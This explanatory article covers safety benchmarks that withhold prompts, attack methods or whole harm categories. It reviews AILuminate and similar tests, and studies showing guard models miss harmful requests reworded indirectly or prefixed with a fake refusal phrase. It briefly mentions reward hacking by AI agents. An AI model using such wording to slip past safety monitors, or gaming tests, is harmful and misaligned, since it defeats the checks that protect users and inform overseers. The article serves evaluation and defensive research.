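# Keeping held-out failure categories secret in public safety benchmarks

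## Published harm lists and the parts of a test that can be hidden

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how often an artificial intelligence system gives harmful answers. An evaluator, such as a company, university group or nonprofit, sends the same requests to many systems, grades the replies against written rules and publishes the results so that buyers, regulators and the public can compare products. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024), an early example from Stanford University, combined five benchmarks covering six kinds of harm (violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception) and tested 24 prominent language models on them. It was created because developers had mostly reported results on narrow selections of tests that were hard to compare.

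Public benchmarks usually come with a harm taxonomy, a published list that defines the kinds of harmful behaviour they cover. Outsiders can use the list to judge what a score means, and developers can use it to decide where to strengthen their safeguards against harm, such as refusal training, filters or monitoring. A system can therefore score well on the listed harms and still fail on others. To check for this, an evaluator can keep part of the test secret, from a handful of prompts to an entire kind of failure, and compare results on the secret and public parts.

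### From a list of harms to a grade

AILuminate, a benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, follows the usual sequence. The nonprofit association MLCommons develops it, and *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version.

The work starts from a taxonomy of twelve hazard categories. Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Another five cover nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialized advice, count as hazards only in some settings, such as an application for children. Each category has a rule that separates acceptable answers from violating ones. For instance, an answer may describe violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. The defamation rule prohibits false and damaging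 claims about living people, but not about people who died at least 25 years ago.

Suppliers then write prompts, the requests that make up the test. Three organizations each wrote about a third of AILuminate's prompts, which are split evenly across the categories and between two imagined users. One user asks directly for something harmful. The other knows a little about safeguards and offers a pretext, such as being an AI-safety researcher. Neither represents an expert attacker who adjusts each attempt based on the previous reply.

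The prompts go one at a time to the system under test. MLCommons defines this as the whole chatbot with its settings fixed, including any filters around the language model, and treats a change to any part as a new system. A grader then labels each answer as violating or not. People would be the best graders, but they are slow and inconsistent, so AILuminate uses a panel of language models, and people check a small share of the answers. MLCommons built the panel to miss as few violations as possible, so it has a high rate of false alarms.

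From the labels comes the violation rate, the share of test prompts to which a system gives an answer that breaks the benchmark's standard:

$$S = \frac{N_{\text{violating}}}{N_{\text{total}}} \times 100\%$$

AILuminate grades a system by dividing its violation rate by that of a reference, $S^{*} = S / S_{\text{ref}}$. The reference rate is the higher of the rates of the two best-scoring systems that have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. If the reference gives violating answers to 2% of prompts, a system earns "Very Good" at 1% or below, "Good" between 1% and 3%, "Fair" from 3% to just under 6%, and "Poor" at 6% or above. "Excellent" has a fixed threshold of 0.1%, or about 12 violating answers in 12,000, which no system had reached when Ghosh and colleagues wrote.

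### Contamination and tuning

A developer can use every published piece of this sequence to raise its score. It can train refusals for the categories in the taxonomy, add published prompts to the training data, and exploit the wording of the rules. For example, AILuminate accepts medical, legal, financial or electoral advice if it comes with a suitable disclaimer, and graders ignore whether the advice is correct. A system could pass that category just by adding a standard disclaimer to all such answers.

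A copy of the grader would be even more useful to a developer, who could install it as a guard model (a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe) and block exactly those answers that the benchmark counts as violations. Ghosh and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping the grader's component models, its training data and the rule that combines its judgements confidential.

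Scores can also rise unintentionally through contamination, the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. MLCommons warns that a developer who records prompts during an online test can easily include them in later training data by accident. The system then handles those prompts well without a matching improvement in general safety.

Tuning to the test means deliberately changing a system to raise its score on known test content, whether or not safety improves by as much. It need not be cheating. A developer that reads "indiscriminate weapons" on the list and trains its model to refuse requests for nerve-gas recipes has made the model safer. But a reader would be wrong to take the improved score as evidence about harms outside the list. Private prompts protect well against contamination but poorly against tuning, because a developer can write thousands of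 training examples from the category definitions alone.

### Five things an evaluator can withhold

The smallest part of a test that can be hidden is the individual prompt. Withheld prompts are unpublished but belong to a published harm category. If a system does well on them, its safeguard works on new requests of the kinds its developer prepared for, and its score does not depend on memorized test items.

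An evaluator can also withhold the wording or language of the requests, for example by testing a familiar harm in slang or in a language absent from the published prompts. *REINS*, a 2026 paper on steering models towards refusal, argues that methods which only detect openly toxic keywords can earn inflated scores on existing benchmarks. Translation alone may not supply the needed variety. Because the main suppliers had used machine translation and a lay understanding of the culture, MLCommons turned to Tattle Civic Tech for AILuminate's Hindi prompts on hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle is an Indian organization that worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists. A good score on withheld wording would show that the safeguard responds to a request's meaning and not only to familiar phrasing.

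Testers can also keep their methods of eliciting harm secret. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past a system's safeguards, such as a role-play or a long conversation that approaches the harmful request gradually. The choice of method makes a large difference. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the French company PRISM Eval used an automatic tool to improve its prompts against a target system, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system often did worse on another. If a system resisted a withheld method, that would show that its protection against a known harm holds up against an attack the developer had not prepared for.

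A withheld category is a kind of failure that the evaluator tests for without naming it to developers beforehand. For example, a benchmark might publish a list covering weapons, crime and self-harm, and secretly test whether a chatbot manipulates users into spending money. The developer then has no list entry to base training examples on. A good score on the secret part would show that the system's safeguards cover at least one kind of harm the evaluator did not announce. The developer may still have prepared for that harm independently, so the score alone cannot prove that the safeguards generalized.

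The evaluator can also hide the scoring rule, meaning the grader, its detailed criteria or the pass mark. A good score then shows that the answers meet a standard the developer could not directly optimize for. If the categories and prompts are public, the score still doesn't show how the model handles unfamiliar harms.

Evaluators can combine these secrets, and each combination lets them compare a system's results on published and withheld material. The generalization gap is the score on published material minus the score on withheld material of comparable difficulty. If a system answers safely on 98% of the published prompts and 91% of the withheld ones, the gap is seven percentage points. For violation rates, where lower is better, evaluators subtract the published rate from the withheld rate, and 9% minus 2% gives the same seven points. Comparable difficulty matters because harder withheld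 prompts would produce a gap even for a system whose developer never looked at the published ones.

### AILuminate's four tests

AILuminate meets that condition by design for individual prompts. Its suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as one test required, and MLCommons randomly split the pool into a hidden official set and a practice set that developers receive to prepare for the test. Each set has 12,000 prompts per language, 1,000 for every category. Because the split was random, an untuned system should score about equally on both sets. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four ways to run the benchmark.

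| Test | Prompts | Grader | May the developer publish the result under MLCommons' name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, openly licensed | Open-source, such as Llama Guard | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, under MLCommons' own licence | Open-source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000, under MLCommons' own licence | Private | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | Private | Yes |

MLCommons' documents conflict on the demo prompts. *Technical Users* describes them as a tenth of the official test, but Ghosh and colleagues and the benchmark's FAQ both place them in the practice set. The second account is more plausible, because the first would mean that part of the confidential test is public.

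MLCommons intends developers to use the offline practice test repeatedly while improving their systems, but asks them not to train on the prompts themselves. It warns that doing so would leave the practice set "diagnostically useless relative to the hidden prompt set". These documents describe no way of enforcing the request. However, a developer who ignores it risks getting an official grade visibly lower than the practice grade, and the hidden set is meant to reveal that gap.

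After an official test, the developer receives a grade report but no record of the prompts its system failed. However, the online test sends prompts to the system under test, which may run on the developer's own servers, where the developer could record them. A double-blind evaluation, in which the developer cannot see the prompts and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights, would prevent this. Practice tests show how the grader classifies individual items, and the online practice test uses the private grader, so a patient developer could learn a good deal about how that grader works. Repeated official tests also risk adaptive overfitting, in which scores become inflated because the developer uses earlier scores on a hidden test to choose later versions.

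MLCommons holds all this material and decides who may see it. It also keeps prompts in reserve for the planned replacement of used test material.

AILuminate hides prompts and a grader, but MLCommons publishes all twelve of its harm categories. Each official prompt belongs to one of them, and the published standard also describes both imagined users. Ghosh and colleagues list bias and expert attackers among the things that the benchmark leaves out. The draft AILuminate Jailbreak Benchmark, which MLCommons describes as an extension of the original, adds adversarial prompts but keeps the same hazard taxonomy. MLCommons is also adapting the twelve categories to local ideas of harm in the Asia-Pacific region.

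### What other public benchmarks hide

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, divides public from private information in nearly the same way. As of December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas, including chemical weapons, harmful manipulation, bias and loss of control. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but it names the benchmarks and risk areas and publishes each model's results. For example, developers can read that Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, and that the score is an average over 25 scenarios, but they don't see the scenarios. Gray Swan has also collected new attacks through 19 public competitions since September 2024, so some of its attack methods may be new to developers even though the harms are not.

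The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, is more open. According to the benchmarking company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. It scores each model on both harmful requests and harmless requests of the same type, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. Its taxonomy lists the risk areas and marks several, including sycophancy and dark patterns (designs that steer users against their own interests), as future scope. Developers thus have advance notice of harms that the index does not yet measure. The company treats tests of ability differently, and in October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that 60% of its Intelligence Index, a composite measure of what models can do, now came from private test sets or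 held-out answers.

One of the four public evaluations in the Safety Index derives from FORTRESS, Scale AI's test of safeguards against national-security risks. *FORTRESS* (2025) describes a public set of 500 adversarial prompts and a private set. Scale Labs gives the total as 1,010 prompts across three domains: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities. These domains have ten subcategories in total. Scale AI says the private prompts are meant to prevent contamination.

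FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, names the domains of harm it tests but withholds some attack methods. Its leaderboard ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists the domains, which include chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Across all domains, it puts the cost at $58 for the weakest of four models and more than $14,000 for the two strongest. FAR.AI says it tested a representative set of attacks and "deliberately held some back", which could mean that it left them unused or only unpublished.

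The wider literature fits this pattern. *REINS* observes that the makers of most safety benchmarks choose a fixed taxonomy when they build them, and cites HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, as examples. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) classed 170 of the 210 benchmarks it examined as tests of "known knowns". That figure is indirect evidence, because an evaluator could test a well-known risk without announcing it.

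The operators of the current public benchmarks described here hide prompts, attack methods or graders, but they name the kinds of harm they test for. None has reported withholding a whole category, though an evaluator could do so without disclosing it.

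## How far scores fall outside published material

None of those operators has published a score for a withheld category, so the evidence that published tests overstate how well safeguards work comes from researchers who wrote new prompts, reworded old ones or kept part of the material out of training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports one of the largest falls in scores, from a test of ten openly available guard models on 1,445 prompts.

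Of these prompts, 1,300 came from published collections, including the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, jailbreaks circulated online in 2022 and 2023, and harmless conversations. Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Most place a request in a professional setting, such as academic research or a company's security test. Each guard classified each prompt once, and Young measured its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that matched the intended ones.

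Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate guard overall. It scored 91.0% on the published prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, a gap of 57.2 percentage points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, with scores of 56.2% and 49.7%. The margin of error on the new prompts is 8.2 points, which could account for all of IBM's gap but only a small part of Alibaba's. Young suspects overfitting to public benchmarks and possibly contamination, but acknowledges that a difference between the two kinds of prompts could also explain the drop.

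### Whether the new prompts were comparable

About 38% of the published prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B correctly passed 97.3% of harmless prompts but caught only 21.8% of harmful ones, so its accuracy drops on any set with a smaller share of harmless prompts, even if the harmful ones are equally hard.

Young's totals allow an estimate of how many harmful prompts each guard caught in each set. The estimates below assume that each guard did as well on the ten harmless new prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

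| Guard | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Gap | Harmful caught, published (estimate) | Harmful caught, new (estimate) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 85% | 38% | 47 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19% | 30 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% | 23% | 26 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% | 44% | 39 |
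| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 33% | 25% | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% | 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 50% | 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 48% | 2 |

Differences in composition between the published and new prompts account for nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap in scores, but none of Qwen3Guard's. The three guards that catch most of the published harmful prompts still score 39 to 61 points lower on the new ones.

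A small gap doesn't necessarily mean a model performs well. LlamaGuard-3-8B misses about four in five harmful prompts regardless of their source, so its score has little room to fall. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young singles out for the best generalization, got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong. In 11.1% of cases, it answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict.

The content of the new prompts is a more serious problem. Young's examples include a plea for a late refund after a grandmother's death, a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and a locksmith's apprentice asking how lockpicking works. The study's totals imply that the guards were meant to refuse all of these. Yet the refund plea fits none of AILuminate's twelve hazard categories, and a guard with a similar policy would be right to let it pass. The annotators agreed closely on the labels,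 but the guards' developers may define harm differently. Part of the measured fall therefore reflects disagreement about what counts as harmful.

The published prompts also varied in difficulty. Across all ten guards, the error rate was between 9% and 28% on JailbreakBench's harmful categories but 57% on one collection of jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023. If publication alone made prompts easy to catch, those old jailbreaks should have been easy too. Young also wrapped the prompts in seven different sets of instructions to the guard, and Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point. Young takes this as a sign that the guard had learned general safety concepts, which is hard to reconcile with severe overfitting.

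Overfitting may still have contributed. To isolate it, Young would have needed new prompts as difficult as the old ones.

### The same requests in milder words

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) varied only how openly harmful requests stated their aim. Karne took 647 requests from three published benchmarks and gave each an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, one of which was the original. Two language models and two human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Karne then set each guard's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts, and recorded the share of harmful requests it flagged.

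| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

In Karne's study, Qwen3Guard's score falls 59 points between the blunt and indirect versions, about as much as it fell in Young's, even though every underlying request was public. Some of the blunt versions were also new text, and Qwen3Guard caught nearly all of them, so unfamiliar text alone had little effect. Because the two studies used different prompts and thresholds, Karne's result cannot establish what caused the fall in Young's, but it shows that a gap this large can arise without contamination.

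The missed requests also matter most, because they are often ones that the model behind the guard would answer. Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. The model answered 12 of the 647 requests at least once when they were worded bluntly and 340 when they were worded indirectly. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a milder one, and for 297 of these, two independent graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Qwen3Guard let 245 of the 344 through. A benchmark made of blunt requests therefore tests a guard mainly on requests that the model would have refused anyway.

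In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited AdvBench and HarmBench, two public datasets that many later benchmarks reuse, and found that overtly incriminating phrases such as "without getting caught" recurred often. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates against 3.5% in its comparison sample. A high score on AdvBench is therefore based on far fewer than 520 independent trials.

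Developers can close much of this gap once they know about it. When Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three wordings, it caught 98% of the requests the model would answer, up from 24%, but it also flagged more harmless text. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels of explicitness reduced the false alarms and lowered the share caught to 89%. Detection also improved on benchmarks outside the training data. So evaluators who withhold indirect wording can expect the secrecy to become less useful after the first report describes that wording.

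### Refusal phrases as a shortcut

A guard can also rely on cues in the answers it checks. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined the published training data for two families of guards. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts contain a refusal, and all of those are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard trained on either set can score well by treating an apology as proof that an answer is safe.

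Feng and colleagues tested for this by adding a short refusal, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request", to the start of harmful answers and leaving the rest unchanged. They counted how often at least one of three such phrases changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they inserted three unrelated sentences, including one about the capital of France.

Adding a polite opening sentence changed WildGuard-7B's verdict on 37.7% of the 282 harmful answers, against 0.7% with the control sentences. It had originally caught only 67.4% of the answers, so it lost more than half of its correct detections. Two guards trained on GR-Train changed their verdicts on 21.7% and 16.0% of the answers, against 5.0% and 5.7% for the controls. For two guards trained on Aegis2 data, whose makers had added varied safe answers beyond plain refusals, the rates were 5.6% and 4.9%, close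 to the control rates.

Ordinary test scores did not reveal these differences. On the unmodified answers, all five guards had F1 scores between 73 and 79. (F1 combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.) The effect also depends on wording. The fragment "fulfill your request" changed none of WildGuard's verdicts, "I cannot" changed 4.6%, and the complete apology changed 37.7%.

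The shortcut also appeared in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers have not disclosed their training data, so the link to lopsided labels in these two families is inferred from the guards' behaviour. The evidence for the other guards is stronger, but it still comes from comparing different models, because Feng and colleagues did not retrain one guard on both balanced and unbalanced data. They suppressed the shortcut in seven guards by switching off a few internal components. The average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards recognized genuine refusals almost as well as before.

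### Leaving out a source or a topic

The studies so far tested finished guards whose training data was often unknown. A researcher who trains the guard can control that data, removing one part and testing on exactly that part. Machine-learning researchers have long used this method in other fields to test whether a model works in a new domain.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts on datasets left out of their training. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of language models. The measure was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With random splits of the same datasets, the main probe reached an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin removed one dataset at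 a time from the training data and tested on it, the pooled AUC was 0.912. Across four language models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

One likely reason is that datasets have recognizable styles. A second classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from the same activations with 89% accuracy. Some of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognizing the source is enough to classify their prompts correctly. Fomin does not conclude that this is the cause, because disabling 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the result. Seven standard methods for improving performance on new domains also failed to close the gap.

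AILuminate's random division of prompts into practice and official sets resembles Fomin's first test. The same three suppliers wrote both sets, so a system tuned to their habits would do equally well on both.

Fomin also removed whole categories of attack from training. Detection of plain harmful requests fell to 44.6%, from 71.1% when only one dataset was removed. Detection hardly changed for jailbreaks, from 70.8% to 69.8%, or for indirect injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads), from 62.3% to 61.6%. The harmful-request category consisted of AdvBench and HarmBench, which closely resemble each other, so removing both left no similar examples in training. But several mixed datasets that contain jailbreaks apparently stayed in training when Fomin removed the jailbreak category. These results come from probes on a single model, and deployed guards may behave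 differently.

Islam and Surdeanu (2026) came closer to testing a withheld category in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. They trained a small guard model on WildGuardMix twice, once with all the data and once without four randomly chosen topics of harm, and compared the F1 scores on those topics.

| Topic | F1 with topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
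| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

For three topics, protection carried over almost completely. The copyright score may understate the loss. Islam and Surdeanu describe the topic labels as belonging to unsafe prompts, and a set with only unsafe prompts leaves no room for false alarms. In that case, with $r$ as the share of prompts caught,

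$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

and the guard's catch rate fell from about 77% to 45%.

The training data still included a topic close to disinformation, material harm caused by misinformation, which may explain the good result for disinformation. The list has no topic that close to copyright. Together with Fomin's result, this suggests that protection carries over mainly to harms that resemble something in the training data. That is only a working assumption, because it rests on two experiments, one of which covered four topics, and neither tested a deployed system.

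The evidence is less direct for models that learn to refuse by themselves. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports results for three models after direct preference optimization, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test prompts in harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, and to 16.5% in more common categories. A method that introduced the training material in stages reduced these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%, but the ratio between them was almost unchanged. The rare categories may simply be harder, and this is a milder test than one using categories that are entirely absent from the training data.

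*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) concludes that models produce different types of harmful answers through a shared mechanism. Its experiments remove parts of a model chosen using one category of harmful request, then test the model on another, after a manual check that no request belongs to both. This gives some reason for optimism, because a developer who could disable the mechanism might protect a system against harms that nobody had listed. However, refusal training and external filters do not necessarily act on this mechanism.

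Commercial filters can miss nearly all violations of unfamiliar rules. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught 4.9% of violations in risk categories based on UNESCO's policies for education, and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail caught 23.1%. Neither raised a false alarm. The two companies may never have intended to enforce such policies, so the low detection rates reflect the filters' scope more than their quality.

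Training can widen that scope. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard with 0.6 billion parameters that beat a Qwen3Guard model of the same size by 60.5 F1 points on one test with unfamiliar policies and 18.3 on another. Specialized guards did less well outside their own field. PolicyGuard-4B, for example, performed well on the first of those tests but failed on a test of AI agents' actions.

### Contamination in tests of ability

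Researchers who test model capabilities met this problem earlier. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues repeated the original collection procedure for ImageNet, a standard image recognition benchmark, to build a new test set. Image classifiers lost accuracy on the new images but kept nearly the same ranking. Heavy tuning to the old test should have hurt some classifiers much more than others, so the result suggested that the new images were slightly harder. In 2024 a team at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic problems modelled on GSM8K. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets can reveal overfitting in individual models, because general difficulty cannot explain why one model loses much more than another of similar ability.

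Other methods check for exposure to the test material itself. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several. A 2024 analysis concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples, but this doesn't establish the effect on scores. Another showed that GPT-4 and Claude could fill in missing parts of real test questions unusually well, a sign of memorization. A third found that models score higher on a benchmark when their training data contains examples from it. None of these methods would detect tuning to a public list of harms.

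### Private tests and saturation

A study by Akhtar and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, seems to count against hiding test material at all. They examined 60 text benchmarks, most of them tests of ability, and found no meaningful difference between public and private ones in saturation, which is when a benchmark's scores no longer separate the best models.

To measure this, Akhtar and colleagues take the scores of the five best models, from $s_1$ down to $s_5$, and compare the difference between first and fifth with the expected error. For a test with $n$ questions, they use

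$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE_\Delta}\right)^2\right]$$

The index $S$ is close to 1 when the five scores are almost equal and close to 0 when they are far apart. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. With an expected error of 3.4 points, the index is 0.92, or "very high" saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

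The usual standard error divides by $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues chose to divide by its square root so that a few enormous tests do not dominate the results. MATH-500 therefore counts as if it had only 22 questions. With all 500, its index would be about 0.14, which they would classify as "low". They report that using $n$ instead moves more than four fifths of the benchmarks into a different class but leaves their order much the same.

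The comparison of public and private tests is weaker still, because it sets 56 public benchmarks against four private ones. Akhtar and colleagues do not identify the four or give the size of the difference. Even if all four had been unsaturated, that would have proved little, because 31 of the 60 benchmarks fell below the 0.7 mark and chance alone would produce such a result about 6% of the time. The study also measures each benchmark's saturation at one moment, so it cannot show whether private tests saturate sooner or later than public ones.

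Akhtar and colleagues found that older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so. These were the most consistent patterns when they considered all the factors together. LiveBench had a saturation index of 0.99, with top scores around 79%, even though its operators regularly replace questions to limit contamination. An evaluator who wants to rank the best systems therefore needs many prompts as well as secret ones.

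Saturation depends on how far apart different models score on one test, while inflation appears as a generalization gap in a single model's scores, so a test can have one without the other. Suppose five models score 80%, 75%, 70%, 65% and 60% on a public test of 1,000 questions, and each would score 20 points lower on new questions of equal difficulty. Every score is inflated by 20 points, but the saturation index is only 0.04. Conversely, if the five best chatbots all refuse 99.9% of the harmful requests in a safety benchmark, the index is close to 1 whether their safeguards work in general or only on that benchmark's list of harms.

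## Choosing between hidden prompts, hidden methods and hidden categories

Evaluators can decide what to hide by first deciding what claim they want to publish. Hidden prompts support claims about new requests for listed harms, hidden methods support claims about unfamiliar attacks, and only hidden categories support claims about harms missing from the list. Broader claims take more resources to test, and developers can dispute them more easily.

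### What each choice supports and costs

Hidden prompts are the cheapest option, and a random split like MLCommons' makes the gap between public and hidden scores easy to interpret. Hidden prompts are enough for a buyer who cares only about the listed harms and worries mainly that models have memorized test items.

Hidden prompts can make too easy a test, though. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems for detecting harmful requests and answers. About three fifths of its 1,100 harmful requests were new, and all of them fell into 11 published categories. Qwen3Guard-8B, the guard that lost 57 points on Young's new prompts, caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. The study included only unambiguous requests and ran the guard in a strict mode that counts doubtful verdicts as harmful. As in Karne's study, new text in plain words did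 little to prevent detection, so an evaluator who hides only the prompts should not expect a large gap in scores.

A hidden method, such as an unusual encoding, takes skilled attackers to devise and loses value once a report describes it. The test also needs harmless requests disguised in the same way. In BELLS-O, the commercial filter Lakera Guard flagged 95.3% of disguised harmful requests, the highest rate of any system, and would have looked like the best defence against unfamiliar attacks if the test had included only harmful requests. But it also flagged 81.9% of disguised harmless requests, so it was reacting largely to the disguise.

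The method should also work against models in general, so Waibl and colleagues left out the kind of prompt that automated tools refine against a single model. If a product's users have no reason to disguise anything, a hidden method measures something few buyers ask about.

A hidden category takes the most work. Somebody has to define the harm, write the rule that separates acceptable answers from violating ones and prepare graders to apply it, all without the public comment that can improve a published category. One category is also a small sample, however many prompts it contains. Suppose a system protects against a share $p$ of all unlisted harms, and the evaluator draws $k$ of those harms at random. The measured share then has a standard error of

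$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and four categories, the standard error is 25 percentage points, whether each category holds 50 prompts or 5,000. In Islam and Surdeanu's experiment, protection carried over to three topics and fell sharply on a fourth, so a test on a single topic could have suggested either that protection carries over or that it doesn't. An evaluator who can include only one hidden category should report what happened in that category and claim nothing about unlisted harms in general. Prompts in a hidden category don't help a buyer who needs assurance about a particular listed harm.

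### The BELLS proposal

*BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) proposed a benchmark that separates familiar failures from new ones. It is meant for safeguards that read everything going into and out of a language-model application, and it has three groups of tests. Established failure tests reuse public datasets on well-defined problems so that buyers can compare products. Emerging failure tests are smaller and cover recently discovered problems, as a stand-in for failures that a safeguard's developer does not know about. Next-gen architecture tests cover AI agents and groups of agents, which existing safeguards could not yet supervise.

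Dorn and colleagues suggested that independent third parties keep some tests for emerging failures private and run them. Scoring familiar and new problems separately would stop a strong result on familiar problems from masking a weak one on new problems. However, the proposal groups hidden methods with hidden categories. Its examples of emerging failures include requests drawn as pictures made of text characters (ASCII art), which disguise a known harm, and in-context reward hacking, in which a model pursues a measurable goal and causes harmful side effects. An evaluator would have to report results for methods and categories separately, because they support different claims.

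Dorn and colleagues built only one test, which was for agents. They recorded 200 playthroughs of text adventure games, half by agents told to act ethically and half by agents told to act as unethically as possible. A simple detector told the two apart almost perfectly after 80 steps. But the detector's designers had chosen the misbehaviour themselves, so the result does not measure how well a detector detects failures its developer never considered.

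The later BELLS studies did not withhold a category either, and both drew their 11 categories from existing policies and taxonomies. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared specialized safeguards with general language models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. On undisguised harmful prompts, the safeguard LLM Guard caught nothing in nine of the 11 categories, and Meta's Prompt Guard caught at most 20% in any category. GPT-4 caught at least 70% in ten categories. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that the specialized products recognize patterns from known jailbreaks and understand little of the content.

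Scope may explain part of that failure. Meta made Prompt Guard to detect attacks on a model, and a blunt question about bombs is not such an attack. For BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues tested each specialized system only on its main purpose, and the best specialized filters then matched the best general models on plain harmful requests. They also tested newer products, so the improvement cannot be attributed to scope alone. A low score on a withheld category would be just as ambiguous, since the filter might be weak or the category might fall outside its purpose.

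A failure on secret material also doesn't prove that the developer was unaware of the problem. Dorn and colleagues publicly named the ASCII art technique in 2024. Two years later, it still had the lowest median detection rate of any technique in BELLS-O, at 11.6%.

### Unknown materials in fingerprint tests

Some evaluators outside AI safety have withheld kinds of attack for years. LivDet, a competition that has run every two years since 2009, tests software that distinguishes a live finger from a replica made of gelatine, latex, glue or a similar material. The University of Cagliari and Clarkson University give entrants training images, then test the software on new ones. The first three editions used essentially the same materials, so entrants could tune their software to them. In 2015 the organizers added two unannounced materials to each scanner's test set.

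*Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) Competition Series* (Ghiani, Yambay and colleagues, 2016) gives results for three of the four best entries, each set to reject 1% of live fingers. The table shows the average share of replicas they accepted as live.

| Scanner | Known materials | Unknown materials | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossmatch | 5.1% | 16.0% | 11 |
| Digital Persona | 48.7% | 53.8% | 5 |
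| Green Bit | 42.2% | 50.8% | 9 |
| Biometrika | 21.4% | 32.4% | 11 |

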